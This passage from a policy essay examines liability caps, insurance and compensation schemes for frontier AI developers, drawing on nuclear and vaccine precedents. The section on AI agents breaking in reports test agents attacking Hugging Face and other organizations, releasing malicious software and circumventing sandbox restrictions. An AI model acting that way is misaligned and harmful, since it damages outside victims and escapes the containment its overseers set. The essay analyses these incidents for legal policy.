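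One $50 million policy would pay 0.5% of a $10 billion loss. The private insurance for the Dresden reactor would have paid a little under 1% of the worst case in WASH-740. A developer can combine several policies, but Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, estimates that even the most heavily insured companies in any industry have at most about $20 billion of coverage. He also expects developers' existing policies to exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failures, which are among the most likely forms of an AI catastrophe.

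In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Less is public about Anthropic's insurance. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also promised indemnities with no upper limit.

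The law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) advises businesses that many traditional policies still cover smaller AI losses, such as a crash involving a self-driving car or discrimination by a hiring tool. But The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. According to the newsletter aicentral's *The coverage gap*, WR Berkley's wording would cover "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

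In January 2026, Verisk, which writes the standard policy forms most American insurers use, added optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert*. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, but few had put them into customers' policies. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients against using any insurer that imposes AI exclusions.

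Insurers worry less about one large claim than about many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and almost never more than $20 million. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance that the model fails for all of them at once. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. It would need about 50 times as much in reserve to sell the same policies.

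AI developers therefore have the same problem as reactor owners did in 1957, and some industry officials have already called for a government backstop. But a lack of insurance doesn't prove that a company will leave. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticized Illinois's SB 3444, and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI point out that a company has no reason to insure against harm it doesn't expect to pay for. Their point was about laws requiring insurance, but it also suggests that the market is small partly because courts have so far made developers pay for very little of the harm that AI might do.

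### Would a developer leave?

According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and $16.8 billion in the third quarter. When it offered shares to the public, investors reportedly ordered about six times as many as were available, although the company had told them in the prospectus that it might be unable to insure itself.

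Those investors may have been counting on a future liability shield or a government rescue, and they can't lose more than they put in. Their willingness to invest is still evidence against the claim that frontier AI needs a liability cap to attract money. In 1956 the group building the Fermi reactor had spent only $8 million, and reactor owners could delay the uninsured risk by not loading fuel. AI developers already face such a risk because the public is using their models.

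Leaving the U.S. market would also be very expensive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029. Thezvi puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic can't cancel most of its cloud contracts, so it would owe much of this money even if it stopped selling models there.

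The leaders of AI companies also have non-financial reasons to stay in the industry. Trout argues that the heads of the main companies seem to believe that whoever wins the race to build human-level AI will shape the future of humanity. People who believe that are unlikely to drop out over the price of insurance. According to thezvi, the prospectus also says that Anthropic won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too.

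General Electric's threat was believable because reactors were a small part of a large company. The closest equivalents in AI are Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. According to Trout, each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. They have the most to lose from a ruinous judgment, but AI is not a sideline for any of them.

The best-known exit threat in AI was about regulation. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI law then being drafted. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The episode is little evidence of how AI developers would respond to lawsuits, but the quick reversal makes future exit threats from OpenAI harder to believe.

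A developer could more easily give up one product. In late 2025, after parents sued over their children's deaths and injuries, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which play fictional characters. This resembles Wyeth's decision to drop its whooping cough vaccine, except that children needed the vaccine. Legislators may want lawsuits to drive a company to withdraw a product that is dangerous for children.

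### The argument about China

The more common threat is that lawsuits will make American developers slower and more cautious, without causing any to leave. Chinese developers would then catch up, and the world would end up using Chinese AI. The United States would lose the economic and military benefits of leading and be no safer, because someone else would have built the dangerous systems anyway.

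The argument that the country will fall behind a rival is harder to test than a company's threat to leave the market, because no company has to say what it will do. It also appeals to officials who don't care whether any one company survives. But fear of a rival doesn't by itself favor a liability shield. In 1956 Democrats used it to argue for government reactors. Today, worry about China could equally justify public research money or faster permits for power plants.

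Moving a laboratory to China wouldn't protect a developer from American lawsuits. People injured by its model in Ohio can generally sue there, wherever the company trained the model. A Chinese company that sells AI in the United States faces the same law, so liability doesn't automatically give it an advantage over American developers.

The argument is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download. A Chinese developer of such a model may have no American assets for a court to seize and no contract with the businesses that run the model. Stricter liability for American developers could push some customers toward these models. But those customers would take on more of the risk themselves, since they would have no developer to sue or to indemnify them.

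Liability also has to be large to slow a developer down. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is about 1% of its cash and short-term investments, and hiring and computing capacity probably constrain the company more than liability does. Public distrust could also slow American AI. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which Americans were more concerned about AI than people in 24 other countries. Schonander and MacCarthy want Congress to affirm that AI companies are responsible for their products, partly to win the public over. A liability shield would weaken that responsibility and add to public distrust.

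### Other suppliers, and the missing regulator

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Thezvi attributes this partly to better models from OpenAI and others, and expects Anthropic to recover because its newest model is ahead. If customers switch suppliers that quickly, they could probably replace any one developer within months, whereas doctors couldn't easily replace Connaught in 1984.

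Competition does less to weaken a threat to leave the market when the whole industry makes it. Most businesses that use AI depend on a few models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and a national liability rule would affect all three companies. But they would have to leave together, and each would gain a great deal by staying if the others left.

The government wants AI, and President Trump has rejected calls to slow it down, but that doesn't give any one developer much power over him. Schonander and MacCarthy mention his administration's export-control order against Anthropic, which they consider arbitrary. Lederle had more leverage in 1984, when no health official would have risked driving it out of the market.

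No American agency licenses AI models the way the AEC licensed reactors and the FDA licensed vaccines. Under one draft bill, a center in the Commerce Department would write voluntary standards. A liability shield would therefore have to depend on rules written by the developer, a private certifier or a new agency. Insurers are a possible substitute, since they often run simulations to measure a model's error rate before insuring it. But a test that satisfies an insurer with $50 million at stake may be far too weak for a $50 billion disaster.

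Weil and Arnold say it would be historically unusual to protect companies from lawsuits in return for light duties, such as publishing information and hiring outside evaluators. The nuclear and vaccine laws support their claim, but Section 230, a 1996 law, does not. It protects websites from most liability for what their users post and requires almost nothing in return. Schonander and MacCarthy credit it with making the modern internet possible, but also blame it for letting social media spread disinformation and harm children's mental health. Developers might cite it as a precedent, but the backlash against it makes it harder to pass another law that protects companies unconditionally.

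### What can injured people already sue for?

Section 230 probably doesn't shield AI developers from liability, because their models help write the harmful content. Under ordinary tort law, a developer that carelessly builds, stores or releases a model can be liable for the injuries and property damage that result, but courts have decided few cases on what reasonable care requires.

Misuse by criminals raises the hardest legal question. Courts usually excuse a company if it couldn't have foreseen the crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that AI companies will have trouble claiming they couldn't, because they keep warning about such crimes themselves. Anthropic's prospectus says that bad actors could use its models to develop weapons and conduct cyberattacks, and a plaintiff's lawyer could read that passage to a jury. Even so, some courts might refuse to hear these suits, as some have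 done with suits against gun manufacturers over shootings.

Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts usually didn't treat it as one unless it was part of a physical object such as a car. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed design-defect claims against Character.AI by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with one of its chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product for those claims. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, and no appeals court reviewed it because the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026.

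The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They claim that ChatGPT encouraged him to do so, that its design was defective and that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI denies responsibility. The solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google for defamation and seeking more than $110 million. Google's AI search summary had included the false claim that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River. The company says the mistake cost it $25 million in sales in 2024.

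These suits could change how developers design their products, but they don't yet threaten the industry's survival. Anthropic's settlement, the largest of the sums above, was less than a tenth of its revenue over six months. It was also for copying books, which legislators' proposed safe harbors would not have covered. But past payments can be a poor guide to future ones, as Lederle learned in 1984.

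### When AI agents break in

AI agents broke into other organizations' computer systems in 2026. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in August on an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined an attack on Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. According to Anadolu Agency, one of the models released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

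Van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a similar case in 2024, in which a model wrote a computer worm during a test and the worm escaped because containment was weak. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable. A suit over a real break-in of this kind would be simpler than most AI cases. The developer ran the agents itself, so there is no customer or criminal to share the blame, and the victim would only have to show that careless containment caused damage.

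The damage may be too small to matter much. A company that finds an intruder has to pay investigators and rebuild some systems, which might cost millions of dollars but not billions. In many states, negligence law also restricts claims for purely financial losses. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, their families would have a much larger claim, and the developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the deaths. Anthropic's prospectus already says that models have been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions," the barriers that keep them inside a test.

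The break-ins have so far led senators of both parties to push for more liability, with civil and criminal penalties for AI companies and their users, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. After the vaccine suits, by contrast, Congress worried about protecting the vaccine supply.

The same incidents show how much victims may depend on a developer to learn what happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes a 2025 case in which Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool against about 30 targets. A target that found the intrusion might never have learned that the hackers had used an AI model, or which one.

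Weil and Arnold expect that investigators will usually be able to connect AI harms to particular systems. That seems right for a large disaster, because governments would investigate it and could demand the developer's records. It is less convincing for a stolen bank password, where the victim may never suspect AI, or for harm done with a downloaded model whose developer keeps no record of its use. Vaccine injuries were hard to trace for a different reason. Families usually knew who had made the vaccine but couldn't be sure it had caused the injury.

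### Could developers gain this bargaining power quickly?

Frontier AI developers have a weaker bargaining position than vaccine makers had in 1986 or nuclear firms had in 1957. Some states have imposed safety duties on developers without shielding them from liability, and no large developer has left those states.

That could change within a year or so, because most businesses renew their insurance annually. Insurers already have AI exclusions on file in nearly every state, so they could adopt them quickly after one bad loss. Hospitals and banks might then refuse to use AI unless its developer promised to pay for any harm. Developers would have to accept more uninsured risk or lose customers. The strongest complaints to Congress might come from those customers, because their threat to stop using AI would be more believable than a developer's threat to stop making it.

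A very large judgment could also reduce the number of suppliers. In 2025 Trout thought that a sudden $20 billion liability could bankrupt many AI startups, possibly including Anthropic. Anthropic could now pay that with about 15% of its cash and short-term investments. But a company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing needs growing revenue and confident lenders, so losing its lenders' confidence after a judgment could hurt it more than the payment itself. Smaller developers would be at risk first. If they failed, the survivors would be harder to replace, as Lederle was after its competitors left.

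Even then, Congress would have to separate a lasting shortage from a temporary one, like the one that eased after Connaught found new insurance. Several observations would help to show whether AI developers had gained real bargaining power:

- **A developer stops selling and stays out.** It would have to give up a useful product, or a whole state, and blame liability. If competitors kept selling the same thing there, the threat would look much weaker.
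- **Insurers put the exclusions into policies, and nobody fills the gap.** Filing a form costs an insurer very little. It would mean more if businesses canceled AI projects because they couldn't find cover at any reasonable price.
- **Liability shows up in prices.** It made up perhaps two-thirds of the price of Lederle's whooping cough vaccine in late 1987. If an AI company raised its prices by a few percent after a judgment and kept its customers, it wouldn't need a shield to survive.
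- **Investors stop paying.** The best test would be a judgment of $10 billion or more for physical harm. If developers could still raise money on similar terms a few months later, it would be hard to argue that the industry couldn't survive without a cap.

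## How would a nuclear-style or vaccine-style scheme work for AI?

Frontier AI developers have found investors without a liability cap, so they don't seem to need one to stay in business. Several researchers want to borrow from the nuclear law anyway, because it makes companies arrange in advance to pay for accidents. Cristian Trout has developed the idea furthest. In his two 2024 papers he proposes compulsory insurance and a government indemnity, and in his 2025 paper he works out when insurers would make AI safer.

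### A cap with compulsory insurance

In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law could define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or the target, such as a power grid. The model's developer would be strictly liable up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable.

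Trout puts liability on developers because they can usually prevent such harm more cheaply than their customers can, especially as models act with less supervision. Protecting everyone else from liability reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money to the developer's policy. The cap keeps premiums affordable. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful, and expects they would build less instead.

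This only works if the cap is well above what a developer could pay by itself, and Trout's figure of $200 billion may be too low for the largest companies. Google and Microsoft each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so the cap could protect some of their own money.

Compulsory insurance would also counter overconfidence. The developers furthest ahead may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, a form of the winner's curse. An insurance premium turns a distant, uncertain loss into a yearly cost that even an optimistic founder has to pay.

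### When would an insurer make AI safer?

In his 2025 paper, Trout compares two ways of requiring insurance. Under the weaker law, many AI companies would have to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, but insurers could exclude catastrophes. Insurers would compete for customers and mostly wait to see what claims came in. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurance companies they own, and these would do little to correct the developers' optimism.

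The law he prefers would apply only to a few frontier developers and to named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer. Captive insurers, which are owned by the companies they insure, wouldn't count.

Nobody sells that much cover now. After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few would offer up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the policy limit. A $300 million policy would cost $18–30 million a year, at least 12 times the usual rate for cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million.

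Lawmakers would therefore have to help create an insurer. Trout proposes that they encourage developers to form a mutual, as nuclear utilities did, and threaten to make insurance companies form a joint pool if the developers refuse. A mutual would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers. Like American Nuclear Insurers, either kind of insurer would probably have no competitors, so it could make demanding inspections without losing customers to a rival.

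But a monopoly insurer may also have a reason to keep safety standards low. Under negligence, courts often judge a company's care by what its industry normally does, so weak industry standards mean fewer successful claims. This is one reason Trout prefers strict liability, under which the insurer pays regardless of the industry's standard.

Legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff object that insurers will struggle to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, as they have with cyber risks. Trout accepts that this is hard, but replies that insurers can still refuse to cover a company that lacks basic precautions, and that even crude premiums based on company size would discourage some risky activity. He also finds that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they know about but can't measure precisely. They do badly with dangers nobody considered, such as the September 11 attacks,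 and a new kind of AI accident could easily be one.

### The government as last insurer

A $2 billion insurance policy would cover only 1% of a $200 billion disaster. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a government indemnity for losses that private insurers can't cover. Any developer training a model above a set level of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run.

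The 1957 nuclear fee depended only on a reactor's power, so an owner couldn't lower it by running the plant more safely. Trout wants the AI fee to depend on the estimated risk, so it would work like a tax on risk. Developers would pay in advance for creating a risk of human extinction, since no government could compensate the victims afterward.

The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

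Suppose the survey asks whether a planned model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. On average, people predict that 10% will say yes, but 30% do. A yes is three times as common as predicted, so it earns a positive score, while a no earns a negative one. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they usually expect their honest answer to be more common than others predict.

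A developer would still want to understate the risk to reduce its fee. Trout suggests making the survey rewards very large, or leaving out a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Under the second remedy, though, a developer might exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees. Developers could also agree to understate the risk, so he would fine collusion, reward whistleblowers, and make sure that independent experts far outnumbered developers.

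The fees would help pay for safety research through quadratic financing, which gives more public money to projects with more contributors. If five developers each gave a project $1 million, the standard formula would add $20 million, but it would add nothing to $5 million from a single developer. The method favors research that many developers want, but a developer could cheat by dividing its gift among five front companies. Trout acknowledges that both the survey and the funding method need more testing.

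*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests a simpler version, in which private insurers and the AI industry pay first and the government covers the rest. It says nuclear power has the same three layers, but for large reactors, Congress has promised only to consider how to compensate victims for damage above the cap. A guaranteed government layer for AI would therefore go further than current nuclear law.

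### Five developers instead of 95 reactors

Developers could also cover one another, as reactor owners do. Suppose five developers copied the nuclear system, including its $16.3 billion total. Insurance for the developer at fault would pay the first $500 million, and all five developers would split the remaining $15.8 billion equally, paying up to about $3.2 billion each.

| | Nuclear pool | AI pool |
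|---|---|---|
| Members | 95 reactors | 5 developers |
| Most each member owes for one accident | $165.9 million | About $3.2 billion |
| Most each pays in a year, on the nuclear schedule | $24.7 million | About $470 million |
| Share of the pooled money owed by the member at fault | About 1% | 20% |
| Fall in the total if one member leaves | About 1% | About 19% |

Anthropic could pay $3.2 billion with about 2.4% of the cash and short-term investments it held in June 2026. A startup with $2 billion in the bank couldn't pay that much, so equal shares could bankrupt small developers or keep them out of the market. A disaster could also reduce all five developers' sales just as their payments came due.

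Under the nuclear figures, a rich developer would owe too little. If Anthropic's model did $50 billion of damage, Anthropic would owe $3.2 billion from its own money. Without the cap, it could owe the full $50 billion and would have enough cash to pay. The small pool leaves more of the cost with the company at fault than the nuclear pool does, but the company would still owe far less than it could without the cap.

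Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a plan that avoids most of this discount. In its simplest form, the other developers would pay only after the company at fault had run out of money. If a company with $30 billion caused $50 billion of damage, it would lose all $30 billion, and four equal rivals would split the remaining $20 billion, owing $5 billion each.

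Friedman would charge riskier developers more, using a formula that might include computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly measure a developer's size rather than its carefulness. Trout found much the same weakness in the nuclear fee. Friedman also worries about bankrupting a company that is close to a safety breakthrough, or whose staff and technology might go to a less scrupulous buyer. He would consider letting the pool help earlier, perhaps with a loan.

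Even a pool without a cap could not cover every loss. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion in costs to the United States from the COVID-19 pandemic. Split among five developers, the Katrina loss would be $25 billion each, which the richest might survive, and the pandemic loss would be $3.2 trillion each, which none could pay.

A small pool gives developers a strong reason to watch one another. Suppose an inspection program would cut one developer's yearly chance of a $16.3 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. Each of the other four would save about $3.2 million a year in expected payments, compared with about $166,000 for each reactor in the nuclear pool. Four companies could also agree more easily than dozens on who pays for the inspections.

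Using inspectors from rival companies would be difficult in AI because developers compete directly and guard their methods. An inspector on loan from a rival might learn how a developer trains its models. Friedman points out that large law firms also compete, yet many insure one another through mutuals. Permanent inspectors employed by the mutual would probably be safer than borrowed ones.

Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption for safety agreements, which could let developers delay a dangerous model together when none would delay it alone. But developers who meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices, and they could misuse the exemption to hold back a useful product or settle on weak standards. The exemption should therefore cover only safety, and a government official should attend the meetings.

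Friedman concedes that the plan also depends on the underlying liability law. If courts rarely hold a developer liable, its rivals have little reason to fear having to help pay the damages.

### Harm that crosses borders

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers how compensation would work when companies in several countries contribute to an injury. For example, a company in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on a free American model and give patients false advice. The local company is easier to sue but may be small, and the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

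Nuclear treaties make the plant's operator liable, and the operator is usually a large company with a fixed site. In AI, the company closest to the harm may have no money, and the developer may not know that company exists. Tran doubts that lawmakers could find one party suitable to hold responsible in every case.

An AI treaty with funding minimums like those of the Paris Convention could exclude poorer countries. The convention requires at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries together. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an AI accident, and Tran thinks that rivalry between the United States and China would make any such treaty hard to negotiate.

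### A no-fault fund for AI injuries

Tran is more hopeful about no-fault compensation, because victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside a system that even its developer may not fully understand. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international no-fault programs covered vaccine injuries even in countries with weak courts. But vaccination protects the public, whereas private companies develop most AI for profit, so a taxpayer-supported fund could leave taxpayers with the losses while the companies kept the profits.

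Tran doesn't design a fund. A fund modeled on the American vaccine program would need a table of injuries presumed to be caused by AI, and only some AI injuries would fit in such a table.

| Injury | Main evidence | Would a presumption make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| A crash while AI was driving | The car's records | Yes |
| An unauthorized payment by an AI agent | Bank and agent records | Usually |
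| A break-in by a developer's own agents | The developer's records | Yes, once someone identifies the developer |
| A suicide after long chatbot conversations | The conversations | No, not for every user |
| A fraud that used an AI-written message | The message | No |

Studies like those behind the vaccine table would be harder to do for chatbots, because people who confide in them may already be more troubled than those who don't. Suppose 100 million people use chatbots, and 1 in 10,000 of them would die by suicide in a year anyway. A table that presumed causation for every user would cover 10,000 deaths a year that the chatbots didn't cause. Compensating those deaths at the vaccine program's $250,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year. Families with strong evidence, such as a chatbot's encouragement in writing, would be better off in an ordinary court.

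Crimes fit a no-fault fund even less well. A vaccine injury is an accidental side effect of using the product as intended, but a criminal chooses the victim and how much to take. If a fund repaid everyone who lost money to an AI-written scam email, two friends could stage a fraud and split the payment. If the fund also replaced lawsuits, developers would have less reason to stop criminals from using their models.

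The vaccine tax is a fixed sum per dose, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a dose. Congress could tax revenue instead. At the rate of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026, a 0.3% tax on that company alone would raise about $200 million a year, roughly what the vaccine program pays out. But a revenue tax would collect little from developers that give their models away, so their competitors would pay for the harm those models caused.

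A flat tax also doesn't reward safety. In his 2025 paper, Trout says national compensation funds with flat charges, such as America's oil-spill fund, weaken care more than any other kind of insurance. Congress could charge more for riskier uses, as it initially did by taxing whooping cough vaccine far more heavily than safer shots, but someone would have to keep the rates current. The health secretary took nearly four years longer than the law allowed to remove one injury from the vaccine table, and AI products can change completely in that time.

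A narrow fund could still work for small losses that leave clear records, such as unauthorized payments. It would resemble the fraud protection on a bank card more than the vaccine program. Larger claims would still go to court, so the fund would do little to limit developers' liability.

### Weil's case for punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticized Illinois's SB 3444, would raise developers' liability instead of capping it. In Noema, he gives an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem in which an AI system kills a million people.

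*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes making a developer pay for the risk of a larger disaster when its AI causes a smaller accident of a related kind. On top of ordinary compensation, a court would award punitive damages based on the disaster that could have happened.

Suppose a flaw in a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage, which nobody could pay for, so the expected harm from the disaster is $10 million. The same flaw creates a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that does $50 million of damage. To make the developer face the whole expected cost, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, because a 1 in 100 chance of paying $1 billion has an expected cost of $10 million. Trout's rules for near disasters would make the developer pay only the $50 million.

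Weil would combine these damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases as models become more dangerous. He was still presenting this combination in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026). Because of the insurance requirement, a developer would need an insurer's approval before training or releasing a model, even if its own managers saw little danger.

American law doesn't currently allow punitive damages of this kind. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks courts have the power to change these rules but that legislatures are more likely to do it.

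Trout objects that such damages might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. He also expects courts to have trouble deciding which small accidents are related to a catastrophe, and to produce inconsistent estimates of the risk. Developers might then decide that good lawyers are a more secure investment than safety measures.

The problem with estimates is serious. Economists' figures for the yearly value of the nuclear cap differed by a factor of 100. If two juries disagreed that much about the disaster in the example, one might award $100 million and the other $10 billion. Trout's fees need the same kind of estimate. However, a survey would at least give every developer a figure before training.

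Weil concedes that his plan won't deter a disaster that is unlikely to have smaller accidents before it. A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. He would therefore limit punitive damages to cases where the best way to prevent the small accident would also have made the disaster less likely.

The disagreement is partly about how much to expect from courts. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects van der Merwe and colleagues' view that lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives. He argues that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. This is a good argument for harm that courts can measure, but his own plan shows how much more difficult measuring harm becomes when it hasn't happened.

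### Terms for an AI liability cap

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose tying liability caps to federal safety certification, an idea they credit to the Price-Anderson Act. They also argue that developers' secrecy about testing makes it hard to check safety claims or establish who is liable. Certification could require developers to keep and disclose records of their testing.

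The law should include a formula for calculating the cap. Congress chose the 1957 nuclear cap almost arbitrarily, and it has never raised the limits on vaccine awards. Adjusting for inflation wouldn't be enough, because AI developers can grow much faster than prices. A cap set at a multiple of each developer's assets would stay above what the developer could pay by itself, which is a condition of Trout's argument.

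AI developers' protection should also end on the law's expiry date. Reactors licensed before the Price-Anderson Act expires would keep their protection, which makes some sense for plants that take years to build and decades to pay for. A developer can withdraw most models within days, so the cap could stop applying to accidents after the expiry date, even for models released before it. Models that anyone can download are an exception, because the developer can't take them back.

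A developer that hides a danger or is grossly negligent should lose its liability cap. Energy Department contractors keep their indemnity even after willful misconduct, which is hard to defend. Victims should still be compensated when a developer loses its cap. The government could pay them and then recover the money from the company, as the 1976 swine flu law allowed.

Like SB 3444, this rule could discourage developers from looking for problems. To counter that, the law should require developers to run specific tests and preserve the results, and it should penalize concealment more heavily than an honest mistake. It could also require them to report a dangerous result within 24 hours, as vaccine makers must.

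These duties should fall on the developers, unlike most of the duties in the 1957 and 1986 laws. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that a government that promises support in advance can ask for something in return, such as better security, more disclosure, or premiums. It would have much less to bargain with after a disaster, when the public would expect it to help anyway.

Finally, the law should name an agency to enforce these terms and set consequences if that agency does nothing. Vaccine manufacturers lost nothing over the missing reports to Congress on safer vaccines. An AI developer's protection could instead lapse each year unless the agency inspected the developer and renewed the protection. Developers would then have a reason to demand inspections, but they would want lenient ones, so the law should require the agency to publish its findings, as the 1957 act required for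 the reactor safety panel's reports.
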